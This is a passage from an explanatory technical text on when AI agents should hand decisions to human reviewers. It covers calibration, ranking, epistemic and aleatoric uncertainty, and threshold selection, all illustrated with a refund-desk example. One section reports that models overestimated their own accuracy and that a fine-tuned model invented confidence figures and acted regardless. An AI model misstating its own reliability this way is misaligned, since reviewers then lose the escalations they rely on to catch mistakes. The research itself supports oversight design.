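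Escalating a fixed share of cases therefore needs only good ranking, while a threshold calculated from costs also needs calibration, at least for scores near it. If the shop sets a different threshold for each item, from 0.55 for a phone cover to 0.94 for a camera, it needs calibration across that range. Tuning the threshold on past cases with known answers can make up for poor calibration. If the scores were squared, tuning would move the shop's threshold from 0.85 to about 0.72, and the same requests would be escalated. The tuned threshold stops working if the relation between score and accuracy changes.

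Calibration is usually the easier of the two to repair. Alves and Vermeersch applied Platt scaling, which passes every score through one S-shaped curve fitted to graded answers. The activation classifier's calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.006, and its AUROC stayed at 0.88. After Platt scaling, every score they tested had a calibration error of 0.020 or less, but stated confidence still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar result for models that label images pixel by pixel. Rescaling left the escalation results unchanged because the pixels were still ranked in the same order, and it made the measured calibration slightly worse.

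Some recalibration methods change how requests rank by confidence. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw outputs by a single fitted number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. The most likely answer to each request stays the same, but when there are three or more possible answers, the order of the requests can change. The lamp and the parcel both started with a highest probability of 0.60. A temperature of 0.5 raises the parcel to 0.82 but the lamp only to 0.71, because the lamp has a strong second candidate. A temperature near 0.5 is realistic. In *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature of 0.542 to a small image classifier whose confidence had been lower than its accuracy.

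### What calibration is worth

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that poor calibration can add. They compare a threshold on the reported score with an ideal rule based on the model's true accuracy at each score. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the threshold's extra loss per case is at most the average gap between reported and true accuracy. At the refund desk, an average gap of 0.03 can cost at most 0.03 × $40, or $1.20 a request.

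The limit holds because the two rules make different choices only when the reported and true accuracies fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The true accuracy is then no further from the threshold than from the reported score, so the loss can't exceed the gap. The actual loss is often much smaller. When squaring moves a request from 0.97 to 0.94, the gap of 0.03 counts towards the limit, but the shop still accepts the request and loses nothing.

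The result assumes the reviewer's expected loss is the same at every score. When that loss varies, Zhang and colleagues add a second term to the limit: the average difference between the reviewer's actual loss and the single value used to set the threshold.

The limit also covers only what calibration can fix. It is zero for the agent that scores every request 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, because that agent is already calibrated. But a score that better separated the requests the agent gets right from those it gets wrong could still save the shop a good deal.

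DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias costs more as it grows, because it moves the effective threshold. If an agent adds 0.05 to each score, a threshold of 0.85 acts like one of 0.80. A request with a true chance of 0.82 then goes through without review at an average cost of $7.20, which a review would have lowered to $6.

### What ranking is worth

To measure the value of ranking, Bouchard compares escalating the lowest-scoring cases with escalating the same number at random. Averaged over every escalation rate from 0 to 100%, the gain in a two-model cascade's accuracy is

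G(fast policy) − G(reviewer), where G = a(1 − a)(AUROC − 0.5).

Here a is the accuracy of the fast policy or the reviewer across all cases. Both AUROCs use the fast policy's score. The first measures how well that score separates the fast policy's right answers from its wrong ones, and the second does the same for the reviewer's answers.

Suppose the refund agent is right on 90% of requests, its score has an AUROC of 0.80, and reviewers are right 95% of the time. The first term is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.027. If the score is unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes, the second AUROC is 0.5 and the second term is zero, so choosing by confidence gains an average of 2.7 percentage points over choosing at random. If low-scoring requests are often hard for reviewers too, and the score predicts their mistakes as well as it predicts the agent's, the second term is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.3, or about 0.014, and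 the gain falls to 1.3 points.

Bouchard tested this with simulated scores in cascades of up to three models. The AUROC for the first model's own answers stayed at 0.90 as the scores increasingly reflected how hard each question was for the other models. But the gain over random escalation fell from 5.7 points to 2.0 on trivia questions, and from 3.9 points to −1.1 on mathematics problems, where random escalation would have been better. An engineer who reports only the usual AUROC would miss this drop.

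Real confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones imperfectly. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant withholding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the figure was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. In a cascade, those right answers would go to the reviewer and take up slots that could have gone to mistakes.

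### A score with three values

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested the stated confidence of three small models on 2,100 decisions about whether students had shown they understood a mathematics problem. Three experts had also judged each case. For each decision, the models gave a number from 0 to 100 in answer to the question "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" Low-confidence decisions went to a larger model from the same company.

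Burleigh measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For each pair, he chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the larger model's. If none did, he chose the best available.

| Small model | Distinct scores | AUROC | Escalated | Kappa of cascade | Kappa of larger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
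| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36 | 0.757 | 47% | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.678 | 13% | 0.783 | 0.810 |

The Claude cascade came close to the larger model's agreement at 76% lower cost. Gemini Flash-Lite reported only three confidence values, nearly all close to 100, so a threshold could split its decisions at no more than two points. Even the highest threshold Burleigh tried, 0.99, left 87% of decisions with Flash-Lite, and the cascade remained measurably worse than the larger model alone. Flash-Lite was more accurate than GPT-5.4 nano, at 89.5% against 88.2%. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so the chosen threshold sent almost half its decisions to the larger model and lost much of the possible saving.

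The measured AUROC also depends on how reliable the answer key is. Claude Haiku's AUROC was 0.876 on cases where all three experts agreed and 0.620 on cases where they split two to one. In the split cases, the majority verdict may be wrong, and a low confidence score may be appropriate.

### Agents that judge their own accuracy

An agent that decides for itself when to escalate must both estimate its own accuracy and weigh the costs, but an observer sees only its choice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju designed their experiments to separate the accuracy estimate from the weighing of costs.

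Besides the loan decisions, the models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. Most were also tested on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, as a check. Every model got the same evidence from the note on a simple rule's accuracy, so differences in escalation mostly reflected how each model weighed the risk.

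A model's size and family did not reliably predict its implicit threshold. The smaller Qwen3.5 model had a threshold of 56% and the larger one 81%, but in the GPT-5 pair the smaller model was more cautious. The estimates above 100%, which is impossible for an accuracy, came from extending a straight line fitted to the results.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the note. If a model now escalated as often as it had when the note gave an accuracy of 90%, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. This indirect method assumes that a model responds to its own doubts as it does to an accuracy stated in a note.

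Averages hid some of the worst errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. Confidence also didn't predict how readily a model escalated. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but still tended to escalate. An agent's escalation rate therefore doesn't show whether its confidence is accurate.

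Stating the cost ratio alone raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 64.7% to 75.8%, though it had barely helped the smaller Qwen model. When GPT-5-mini also reasoned for longer, its share rose to 87.1%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on three of the tasks with cost ratios from 2 to 50. It then made the right choice every time on the film task, which it had not seen in training, but the note still gave it the accuracy figure, so it only had to do the arithmetic. Without the note, it chose correctly about 84% of the time on average. That average includes very high and low cost ratios, where almost any accuracy estimate leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 4, where the model should escalate when its estimated accuracy is below 75%, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It usually made up an estimate between 75% and 85%, so it acted whether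 or not it was likely to be right.

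## Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as triggers

An agent's confidence about a request can be 0.5 because it has seen few similar requests, or because it has seen thousands and half were fraudulent. More training examples would reduce the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but not the second, called aleatoric. A confidence threshold treats the two alike. Some researchers argue that only epistemic uncertainty should trigger review.

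### Definitions

Let p(y|x) be the true probability of answer y among all cases with input x. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of this distribution. If half of all empty-parcel claims with a certain kind of order record are honest, an agent that knows this exactly will still get half of them wrong. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing p(y|x). *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, points out that someone who knew p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about x, even if several answers remained possible.

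In *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, O'Donoghue (2018) gives the example of a biased coin. Each flip improves the estimate of how often it lands heads, so epistemic uncertainty shrinks, but the next flip is as random as ever.

O'Donoghue lists "parametric", "Bayesian" and "model" uncertainty as other names for epistemic uncertainty. Taken literally, "parametric" is narrower, since it covers only uncertainty about the values of a model's parameters, such as the coin's bias. Epistemic uncertainty also includes uncertainty about whether the model has the right form. If the coin wears down and its bias drifts, an observer who assumes a fixed bias lacks knowledge that no value of that parameter can represent.

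### Splitting the total

Engineers usually estimate the two kinds with an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task. They average the members' predictions and compute the entropy of the average. This total splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement between members.

In symbols, H[Y|x] = E[H[Y|x,θ]] + I[Y;θ|x], where Y is the answer and θ stands for the parameters of a randomly picked member. The average entropy, E[H[Y|x,θ]], is the aleatoric estimate, and the disagreement, I[Y;θ|x], formally called mutual information, is the epistemic estimate. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes mutual information as the expected drop in uncertainty about the answer from learning the model's parameters.

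Suppose ten refund models each give a probability that the shop should pay. In all three cases below, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit.

| Members' probabilities | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Disagreement (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten give 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Five give 0.9 and five give 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Five give 1 and five give 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

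A confidence threshold of 0.85 escalates all three cases. A trigger that fires when disagreement among the members exceeds 0.3 bits escalates only the two cases in which they differ. The agent decides the third case, in which every member gives even odds.

### The argument for an epistemic trigger

The argument for escalating on epistemic uncertainty is that a reviewer can correct only mistakes that more knowledge would have prevented. Epistemic uncertainty measures how much of the agent's doubt more knowledge would remove, so the system should escalate when this uncertainty is high. Any review triggered by aleatoric uncertainty is wasted effort.

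Cases that nobody can answer support this view. When Jitkrittum and colleagues randomized the labels of some classes, a confidence threshold kept escalating images from those classes to a reviewer that did no better. If every member of an ensemble had learned that those labels were random, the members would predict similar class probabilities, so an epistemic trigger based on their disagreement would leave the images with the fast policy.

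Disagreement between models can also reveal mistakes that one model makes confidently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) used disagreement between language models as its epistemic score, alongside an aleatoric score from a single model. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, the wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic scores than the right ones. The difference shrank as aleatoric uncertainty rose. Cross-model disagreement is therefore most useful where an ordinary confidence trigger would not escalate. Some Bayesian imitation learners with safety proofs use the same idea and ask for help when plausible models of the person they imitate disagree.

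Both premises of the argument have exceptions, however, and some of them are common at a refund desk.

### What a reviewer can resolve

Review may help with aleatoric uncertainty when the reviewer has information the agent lacks, because this uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. *JUCAL* notes that measuring additional features can reduce it. A coin toss, for example, becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes.

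For example, suppose a customer reports an empty parcel, and all ten models assign a 50% probability that the claim is honest. The reviewer can phone the courier, who weighed the parcel at the depot. If the review and the call cost $7 together and the reviewer still gets 5% of such claims wrong, escalation costs $9 on average, compared with $20 for leaving the decision to the agent. But an epistemic trigger would never escalate the claim, because the models all agree.

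Some decisions need a person even when that person can't predict the outcome better than the models can. Suppose a customer wants a refund on a $5,000 watch, and every model gives a 10% chance that the claim is false. A manager has no better information but may still have to approve the payment, because the shop wants someone to answer for a loss of that size. The break-even calculation leaves this out because it uses only average losses. A risk-averse decision-maker also cares how much the outcome can vary, and O'Donoghue notes that "risk" in finance and insurance refers to aleatoric uncertainty.

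High epistemic uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the reviewer knows more. In the first week of selling downloadable games, the shop's staff may understand licence keys no better than the agent does. Soen and colleagues argue that ambiguity should count towards escalation only when it favours the reviewer. Their theory reweights the possible answers according to the reviewer's loss on each, then applies Chow's rule to the reweighted probabilities. The decision still depends on the reviewer's advantage, q − p, which neither kind of uncertainty measures directly.

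### Knowledge gaps without disagreement

The other premise is that epistemic uncertainty measures what more knowledge would remove, but whether it does depends on how engineers estimate it. Ensemble members usually learn from the same data and often have the same design, so they can make the same mistakes. Suppose all ten models learned a shop's old 30-day return window, and the shop then cuts it to 14 days. Each model still assigns a probability of 0.97 to approving a return on day 20. The aleatoric estimate is 0.19 bits and the epistemic estimate is zero, so the policy issues the wrong refund without calling the reviewer.

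Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure how much of a knowledge gap disagreement can reveal. They start with the average loss of the members when predicting the next token, and subtract the loss of a perfect predictor. What remains is the members' epistemic loss, and it has two parts:

epistemic loss = (members' average loss − loss of the pooled prediction) + (loss of the pooled prediction − perfect predictor's loss).

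Pooling the predictions recovers the first bracket, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the visible part. The rest is invisible to the ensemble because all its members share the error. If the members' average loss is 1.00, the pool's is 0.96 and a perfect predictor's is 0.80, then 0.04 of the 0.20 epistemic loss is visible, or a fifth. Part of the invisible loss comes from limited capacity, which training more models of the same design won't fix because none of them can represent the right answer.

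Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, contradicts its usual definition as the uncertainty that more data can reduce. The proof uses an example that can be adapted to the refund desk. Suppose all past requests concern parcels, and the shop refunds either every downloadable game or none, with equal probability. A million more parcel requests would teach the agent nothing about the rule for games, though one decided game request would settle it. Mutual information counts this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, yet more training data of the existing kind would not reduce it.

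Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. The distinction can matter a good deal for escalation because a reviewer can be that different source. A single review of a game request may help more than any amount of retraining on parcels.

An ensemble can miss this kind of uncertainty entirely. Young shows that when training leads every member to the best prediction the data allow, disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. At the refund desk, all ten models would give the first game request even odds, as in the table's first row. The uncertainty would look purely aleatoric, although a phone call to the manager would resolve it completely.

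Young also analyses networks trained to fit one fixed dataset exactly. Disagreement between these networks equals the noise left over from their random starting weights, and the engineer sets the scale of that noise. Changing a training setting could therefore raise or lower the uncertainty estimate without changing what the models have learned.

### Choosing a response

The type of uncertainty can suggest what help an agent should seek, even when it is a poor guide to whether the agent needs help. Lin and colleagues note that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing environments, and that introspection on the model cannot estimate this part. At the refund desk, the right response depends on the source of the doubt.

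| Source of doubt | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer knows a rule the agent hasn't learned | First claim about a licence key | Hand the case off |
| The request has more than one meaning | Two orders match the description | Ask the customer |
| Someone else holds a missing fact | The courier weighed the parcel | Hand off to a person who can find out |
| The agent keeps failing on a new type of request | A month of licence-key claims | Retrain on the reviewed cases |
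| Nobody can improve the odds | The courier lost the delivery record | Accept the risk, or have a manager approve it |

Asking the customer resolves uncertainty that would otherwise be aleatoric for the agent, because the answer adds an input. Retraining reduces only epistemic uncertainty, but it helps with many future cases, whereas a handoff fixes one. The shop may need both for licence keys.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a robot that chooses between three of these responses. Its trained policy proposes several actions, and a second model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, then picks the one that best fits the user's instruction, or "none of the above".

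The robot doesn't act on that choice directly, because the model can be overconfident. Yuan and colleagues use conformal prediction, which uses scores on labelled examples to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. If the set contains a single action, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question, such as whether to put a block on the left or the right. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and uses the correction to train an addition to its policy.

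In ambiguous situations, the system did 30% better than earlier methods that left the vision-language model uncalibrated. It also reserved physical corrections, which take more human effort than answering a question, for tasks its policy could not do. The robot separates ambiguity from inability by checking which options remain, without estimating entropy or disagreement. A system can therefore choose between asking and retraining without measuring the two kinds of uncertainty. The method's statistical guarantee requires the calibration tasks to come from the same distribution as the tasks the robot meets in use.

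### Two earlier approaches

Earlier work on agents that act over many steps had already used both kinds of uncertainty. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, made a simulated robot ask for help when its future reward was hard to predict. During training, the robot learned the average return (the total reward still to come) and the average squared return from each position. The variance of the return is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. In use, the robot called an expert when this variance exceeded a threshold.

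In one test, the robot crossed a slippery grid with traps. Its moves went in the chosen direction with a probability of 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise, while the expert's moves always went in the chosen direction. In another, the robot could see only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it, while the expert could see the whole map. The method made no expert calls during training, but it used its calls at least as well as an agent that had made thousands during training.

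Much of this uncertainty was aleatoric. On the slippery grid, even a robot with a perfect policy could slide into a trap, so further learning would not have helped. The expert could help because its moves did not slip. Singi and colleagues contrast their method with the earlier RCMP, in which the agent asks for help when several estimates of future reward disagree. Such an epistemic trigger would be unlikely to fire once the estimates converged, even where the ice was dangerous.

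*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) bases escalation on expected benefit and uses the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to explain it. At each step of a patient's treatment, the system estimates the probability that handing over now would lead to a better long-term outcome than waiting one more step, after subtracting a penalty for the handover. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the clinician decides. The system then divides the variance of the predicted outcome much as the entropy formula divides total entropy. The average variance within each plausible model of the patient is the aleatoric part, and the variance between the models' average predictions is the epistemic part, which the paper calls modelling uncertainty.

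At the first handover in sample runs of two simulations, modelling uncertainty was 0.233 out of a total of 26.190 in an artificial task and 34.160 out of 3,418.17 in a diabetes simulator. That is about 1% of the total in both cases, so a trigger based on its share would have had almost no signal. Yet handovers helped in the diabetes simulator, where the automated policy achieved an average value of 13.2 alone and 36.9 with handovers, compared with 34.2 for the simulated clinician alone. The system handed over about 40% of decisions.

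Accounting for uncertainty mattered more in two case studies based on HIV treatment records. When the system ignored it and relied on a single model of how patients respond, the average value fell from 14.8 to 9.3 in one study and from 8.8 to 6.5 in the other. The system escalated well because it compared outcomes with and without the clinician, taking both kinds of uncertainty into account.

### Three ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty

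A trigger that treats epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty differently has to measure them separately. A deep ensemble does this by comparing the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights, which requires training and running all of them.

Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute to train than an ensemble. Dropout switches off random units in a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this during use. Engineers run the same input many times, and each run serves as a slightly different ensemble member. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, cite proof that dropout's estimates don't settle as the model sees more data. They also say that with a limited number of runs or members, neither dropout nor an ensemble is guaranteed to give meaningful estimates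 on extreme inputs.

Distance-based methods need only one network. They compare its internal representation of a new input with those of the training inputs and treat a large distance as a sign of missing knowledge. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice and accounts for how widely the training inputs are spread in each direction. A licence-key claim might lie far from every parcel request even if the agent is confident about it, because networks can be confident about inputs far from their training data.

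### How far the estimates overlap

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether such methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They compared 19 methods on image classification and applied the entropy formula to the twelve that produce a range of predictions for each input. They then measured the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which shows how similarly the two order the same cases (1 means the same order). On ImageNet, it was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

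Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains fewer training examples of ambiguous pictures, which raises models' epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Any correlation beyond that comes from the estimates failing to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. At the refund desk, if the correlation were near the top of the range, an "epistemic" trigger and an "aleatoric" trigger would escalate largely the same requests.

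Combining two unrelated methods worked better. The rank correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. The distance was the best of the tested scores at recognising digitally corrupted pictures but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on normal pictures, so it can only supplement a confidence score. It had an advantage in the test, though, because Mucsányi and colleagues had trained only this method specifically to detect corruptions of that strength. With stronger corruptions, its lead disappeared. Another distance-based method, DDU, was the worst at recognising corrupted pictures, with an AUROC of 0.675.

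Aleatoric estimates were also imprecise. Mucsányi and colleagues compared them with how much human annotators disagreed about each picture, and almost every method had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. The highest possible correlation is unknown, but it is below 1 because many pictures have the same level of disagreement.

A common test of epistemic scores can hide this overlap. Researchers remove the most uncertain cases and check whether accuracy improves on the rest. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control, points out that removing ambiguous cases also improves accuracy. A good result therefore doesn't show that the score detects missing knowledge.

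Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, ask a language model whether it can answer a question and use the probability of "Yes", combined across the model's layers and the words of the prompt, as a confidence score. The system can then escalate before generating an answer. They aim mostly to measure epistemic uncertainty and refer to a "parametric knowledge boundary", the limit of what a model's parameters store. But they test the score by checking whether the model's answer is correct, which depends on both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. With a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the score's AUROC for predicting correct answers was 0.647 on trivia and 0.607 on science questions.

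### Epistemic estimates in large models

Even an estimate that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in one model may not work in a larger one. In theory, a model with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways, so ensemble members should disagree more. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found the opposite. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks, varying network size and the number of training images. On handwritten digits, larger networks disagreed less. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks with little training data, where theory predicts the most disagreement. Monte Carlo dropout showed a similar pattern.

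The low estimates affected how well the networks recognised unfamiliar inputs. Fellaji and Pennerath tested the CIFAR-10 networks on pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data. Large networks trained on few pictures gave higher epistemic estimates for familiar photographs than for house numbers, so the estimates detected unfamiliar pictures worse than chance. Small networks trained on many pictures had the same problem. Detection worked well for large networks trained on many pictures.

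Kirsch suggests an explanation based on ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Each member averages the predictions of several networks. The more networks a member includes, the closer its average comes to the average over all possible networks, so the members' predictions converge even though the networks inside them still differ. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups of increasing size, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement between them shrank and the AUROC for recognising house numbers slowly declined.

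A wide network may act as an ensemble in the same way, averaging over many internal parts that would give different answers on their own. To test this, Kirsch searched a single wide digit classifier for ten smaller networks that still worked but used different connections. The disagreement among these ten was close to that of a fully trained ensemble. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Using the extracted networks to recognise unfamiliar pictures also worked less well than using the original network's ordinary entropy.

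Disagreement can be low and still rank inputs well. In Kirsch's digit experiment, wider networks disagreed less on every dataset but became slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing. After an upgrade to a wider network, a fixed threshold of 0.3 bits might stop triggering escalations, while escalating the 200 requests with the most disagreement would still work. In the weak regions that Fellaji and Pennerath found on CIFAR-10, even the ranking failed, so escalating a fixed share of requests would not have helped.

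*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that no tractable method exists for estimating the mutual information between answers and parameters at the scale of language models, and substitutes a variance-based approximation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoid the full calculation by comparing existing models of similar size, such as ones trained identically except for the random seed.

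Across 72 such comparisons, disagreement fell slowly as models grew, and the invisible part of the epistemic loss fell faster. For pairs of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the visible part by about 24% and the invisible part by about 47%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the epistemic loss. This is more encouraging than the image results, though the size of that share depends on an estimate of a perfect predictor's loss. Models also disagreed more on specialised material such as chess games, chemical notation and formal proofs than on ordinary web text.

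Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models disagree less when they share more of their training before separating, so the cheapest ensembles to build are the least useful for detecting uncertainty. A team could fine-tune one language model ten times for little money, but the ten versions would share most of their training and would probably fail on most of the same inputs. A few models from different developers would be a better source of disagreement.

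### Disputes about the distinction

Researchers also disagree about what the two terms mean. *Position* (2025), which calls for reassessing uncertainty measures for language-model agents, considers someone who is certain that an event's probability is either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which. This person's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models. It is much lower if it depends on how many models remain plausible, because only two are left. Under that second definition, someone who considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible is more uncertain, even though the plausible models disagree less on average.

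Guo and colleagues use the terms differently again. They had a language model classify wrong answers by tone, labelling confident mistakes "epistemic" and hesitant ones "aleatoric". A model's statement that it has no information about a topic would normally be a clear example of epistemic uncertainty, but they label it aleatoric. An engineer who adopts a trigger described as epistemic needs to check which quantity it computes.

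Others question whether the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty exists outside a particular model. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), what one model treats as noise can become a pattern in a model that tracks more variables. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that mutual information can be a poor guide to how much uncertainty more data will eventually remove, especially when the model has seen little data. It also warns that a model's uncertainty alone isn't a reliable sign of whether to trust the model, and that deployment needs some external check.

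A team can set a trigger without settling these disputes. It can add entropy, disagreement and distance to the inputs of a rule trained on past cases to predict how much better the reviewer would do than the fast policy, and keep whichever improve the prediction. Disagreement is then useful if it identifies requests that reviewers decide better, whatever kind of uncertainty it measures.

Past cases help less when the categories are wrong. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether a model has the right variables and categories, and notes that standard statistical tools operate inside a chosen frame without testing it. Suppose a thief takes over a customer's account and requests a refund to a new card. Ten models whose only options are a full refund, a partial refund and a refusal may all confidently choose the full refund,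 because the order and the return are genuine. The right response is to freeze the account, which isn't one of the options. Adding a "none of the above" option, as Yuan and colleagues do, at least gives the agent a way to pass the case on.

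## Choosing a threshold from data

The shop can calculate its threshold of 0.85 from costs only if the agent's scores are well calibrated. Otherwise, engineers can choose a threshold using the agent's scores on past cases. They can try many thresholds and keep the cheapest that meets an accuracy target, or set the threshold so that a fixed share of cases goes to review. They can also use conformal prediction to find the plausible answers for each case, and escalate when there is more than one.

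### Sweeping for an accuracy target

A sweep needs a calibration set in which both the agent and the reviewers have decided every case. The engineer then follows these steps:

1. List some candidate thresholds.
2. Replay the past cases at each threshold, keeping the agent's decision where its score is high enough and using the reviewer's decision elsewhere.
3. Record the accuracy of the final decisions and the number of escalations.
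4. Discard every threshold that misses the accuracy target.
5. Choose the lowest threshold left, because it needs the fewest reviews. If none is left, send every case to review.

The table shows invented results for 1,000 past refund requests.

| Threshold | Escalated | Agent's mistakes accepted | Reviewers' mistakes | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 0.70 | 80 | 64 | 4 | 93.2% |
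| 0.85 | 150 | 48 | 8 | 94.4% |
| 0.92 | 280 | 33 | 14 | 95.3% |

For a target accuracy of 94%, the sweep gives a threshold of 0.85. A target of 95% requires a threshold of 0.92, which would escalate more requests than the staff can review. At 0.92, the agent and reviewers together would be slightly more accurate than reviewers alone, who would achieve 95%, because the agent errs on only 4.6% of the requests it keeps.

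The error target can also apply only to accepted decisions. In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) built a sales assistant that decides whether to commit to a price quote after a customer asks for a change. They set the threshold at 0.739, the lowest value at which no more than 10% of accepted decisions were wrong on validation data. Of the 574 test decisions the assistant settled automatically, 10.6% were wrong, and the small excess over 10% could be due to chance. The same rule set the threshold for a slower second model at 0.997. That model settled only 1.5% of the commitment decisions, and a salesperson had to take most of the doubtful ones.

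### A cheap judge and an expensive one

Companies often use language models to judge other models' output, and the most accurate judges are expensive. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheap judge that passes doubtful items to a stronger one. The cheap judge, JEV, is a commercial model that returns only a probability for each allowed verdict. The stronger judge, GPT-6 Astra, costs 277 times as much per judgment. The judges decided which of two answers was better, or whether the evidence supported an answer.

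At a threshold of 0.9, the cascade escalated 23% of 4,850 items. It was right on 90.2% of all items, compared with 90.0% for its reviewer, GPT-6, alone, and cost a third as much. Escalating items at random for the same cost gave 89.0%. The cascade could beat GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes.

The best threshold varied widely between types of work. On RewardBench, a collection of mostly ordinary comparisons between answers, the cascade could stay within half a point of GPT-6 without escalating any items. On HaluEval, which tests answers against supplied evidence, it needed a threshold of 0.8 to stay that close and escalated 11% of items. On JudgeBench, where judges have to work out whether difficult answers are correct, it needed 0.99 and escalated 90%.

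Li and colleagues found these thresholds on the same items they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the results. In a stricter test, they chose the threshold on 96 pairs of answers and fixed it before looking at the results for 1,610 others. They again chose 0.9. The cascade escalated 31.5% of the new pairs and was right on 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6, at 41% of GPT-6's fee.

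JEV's confidence was much less useful on two other workloads. In the first, the wrong answer in each pair had the more elaborate style. The AUROC of JEV's confidence was 0.76 on these pairs, compared with 0.84 on pairs with matching styles. With a threshold of 0.9, the cascade was one point less accurate than GPT-6, and matching GPT-6 would have required escalating 76% of pairs. The second workload was spotting false statements in general prose with no reference text. JEV was right on 53.5% of these items, but its confidence averaged 0.91 and had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, so no threshold could help. The two other judges tested did about as badly.

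A sweep also depends on correct labels. A member of the research team checked 26 HaluEval answers that both judges had apparently misjudged, and found that the evidence didn't support the label on 24. Such labels make accepted decisions look less accurate than they are, so an engineer may set the threshold too high and request reviews that correct nothing.

### Sampling error

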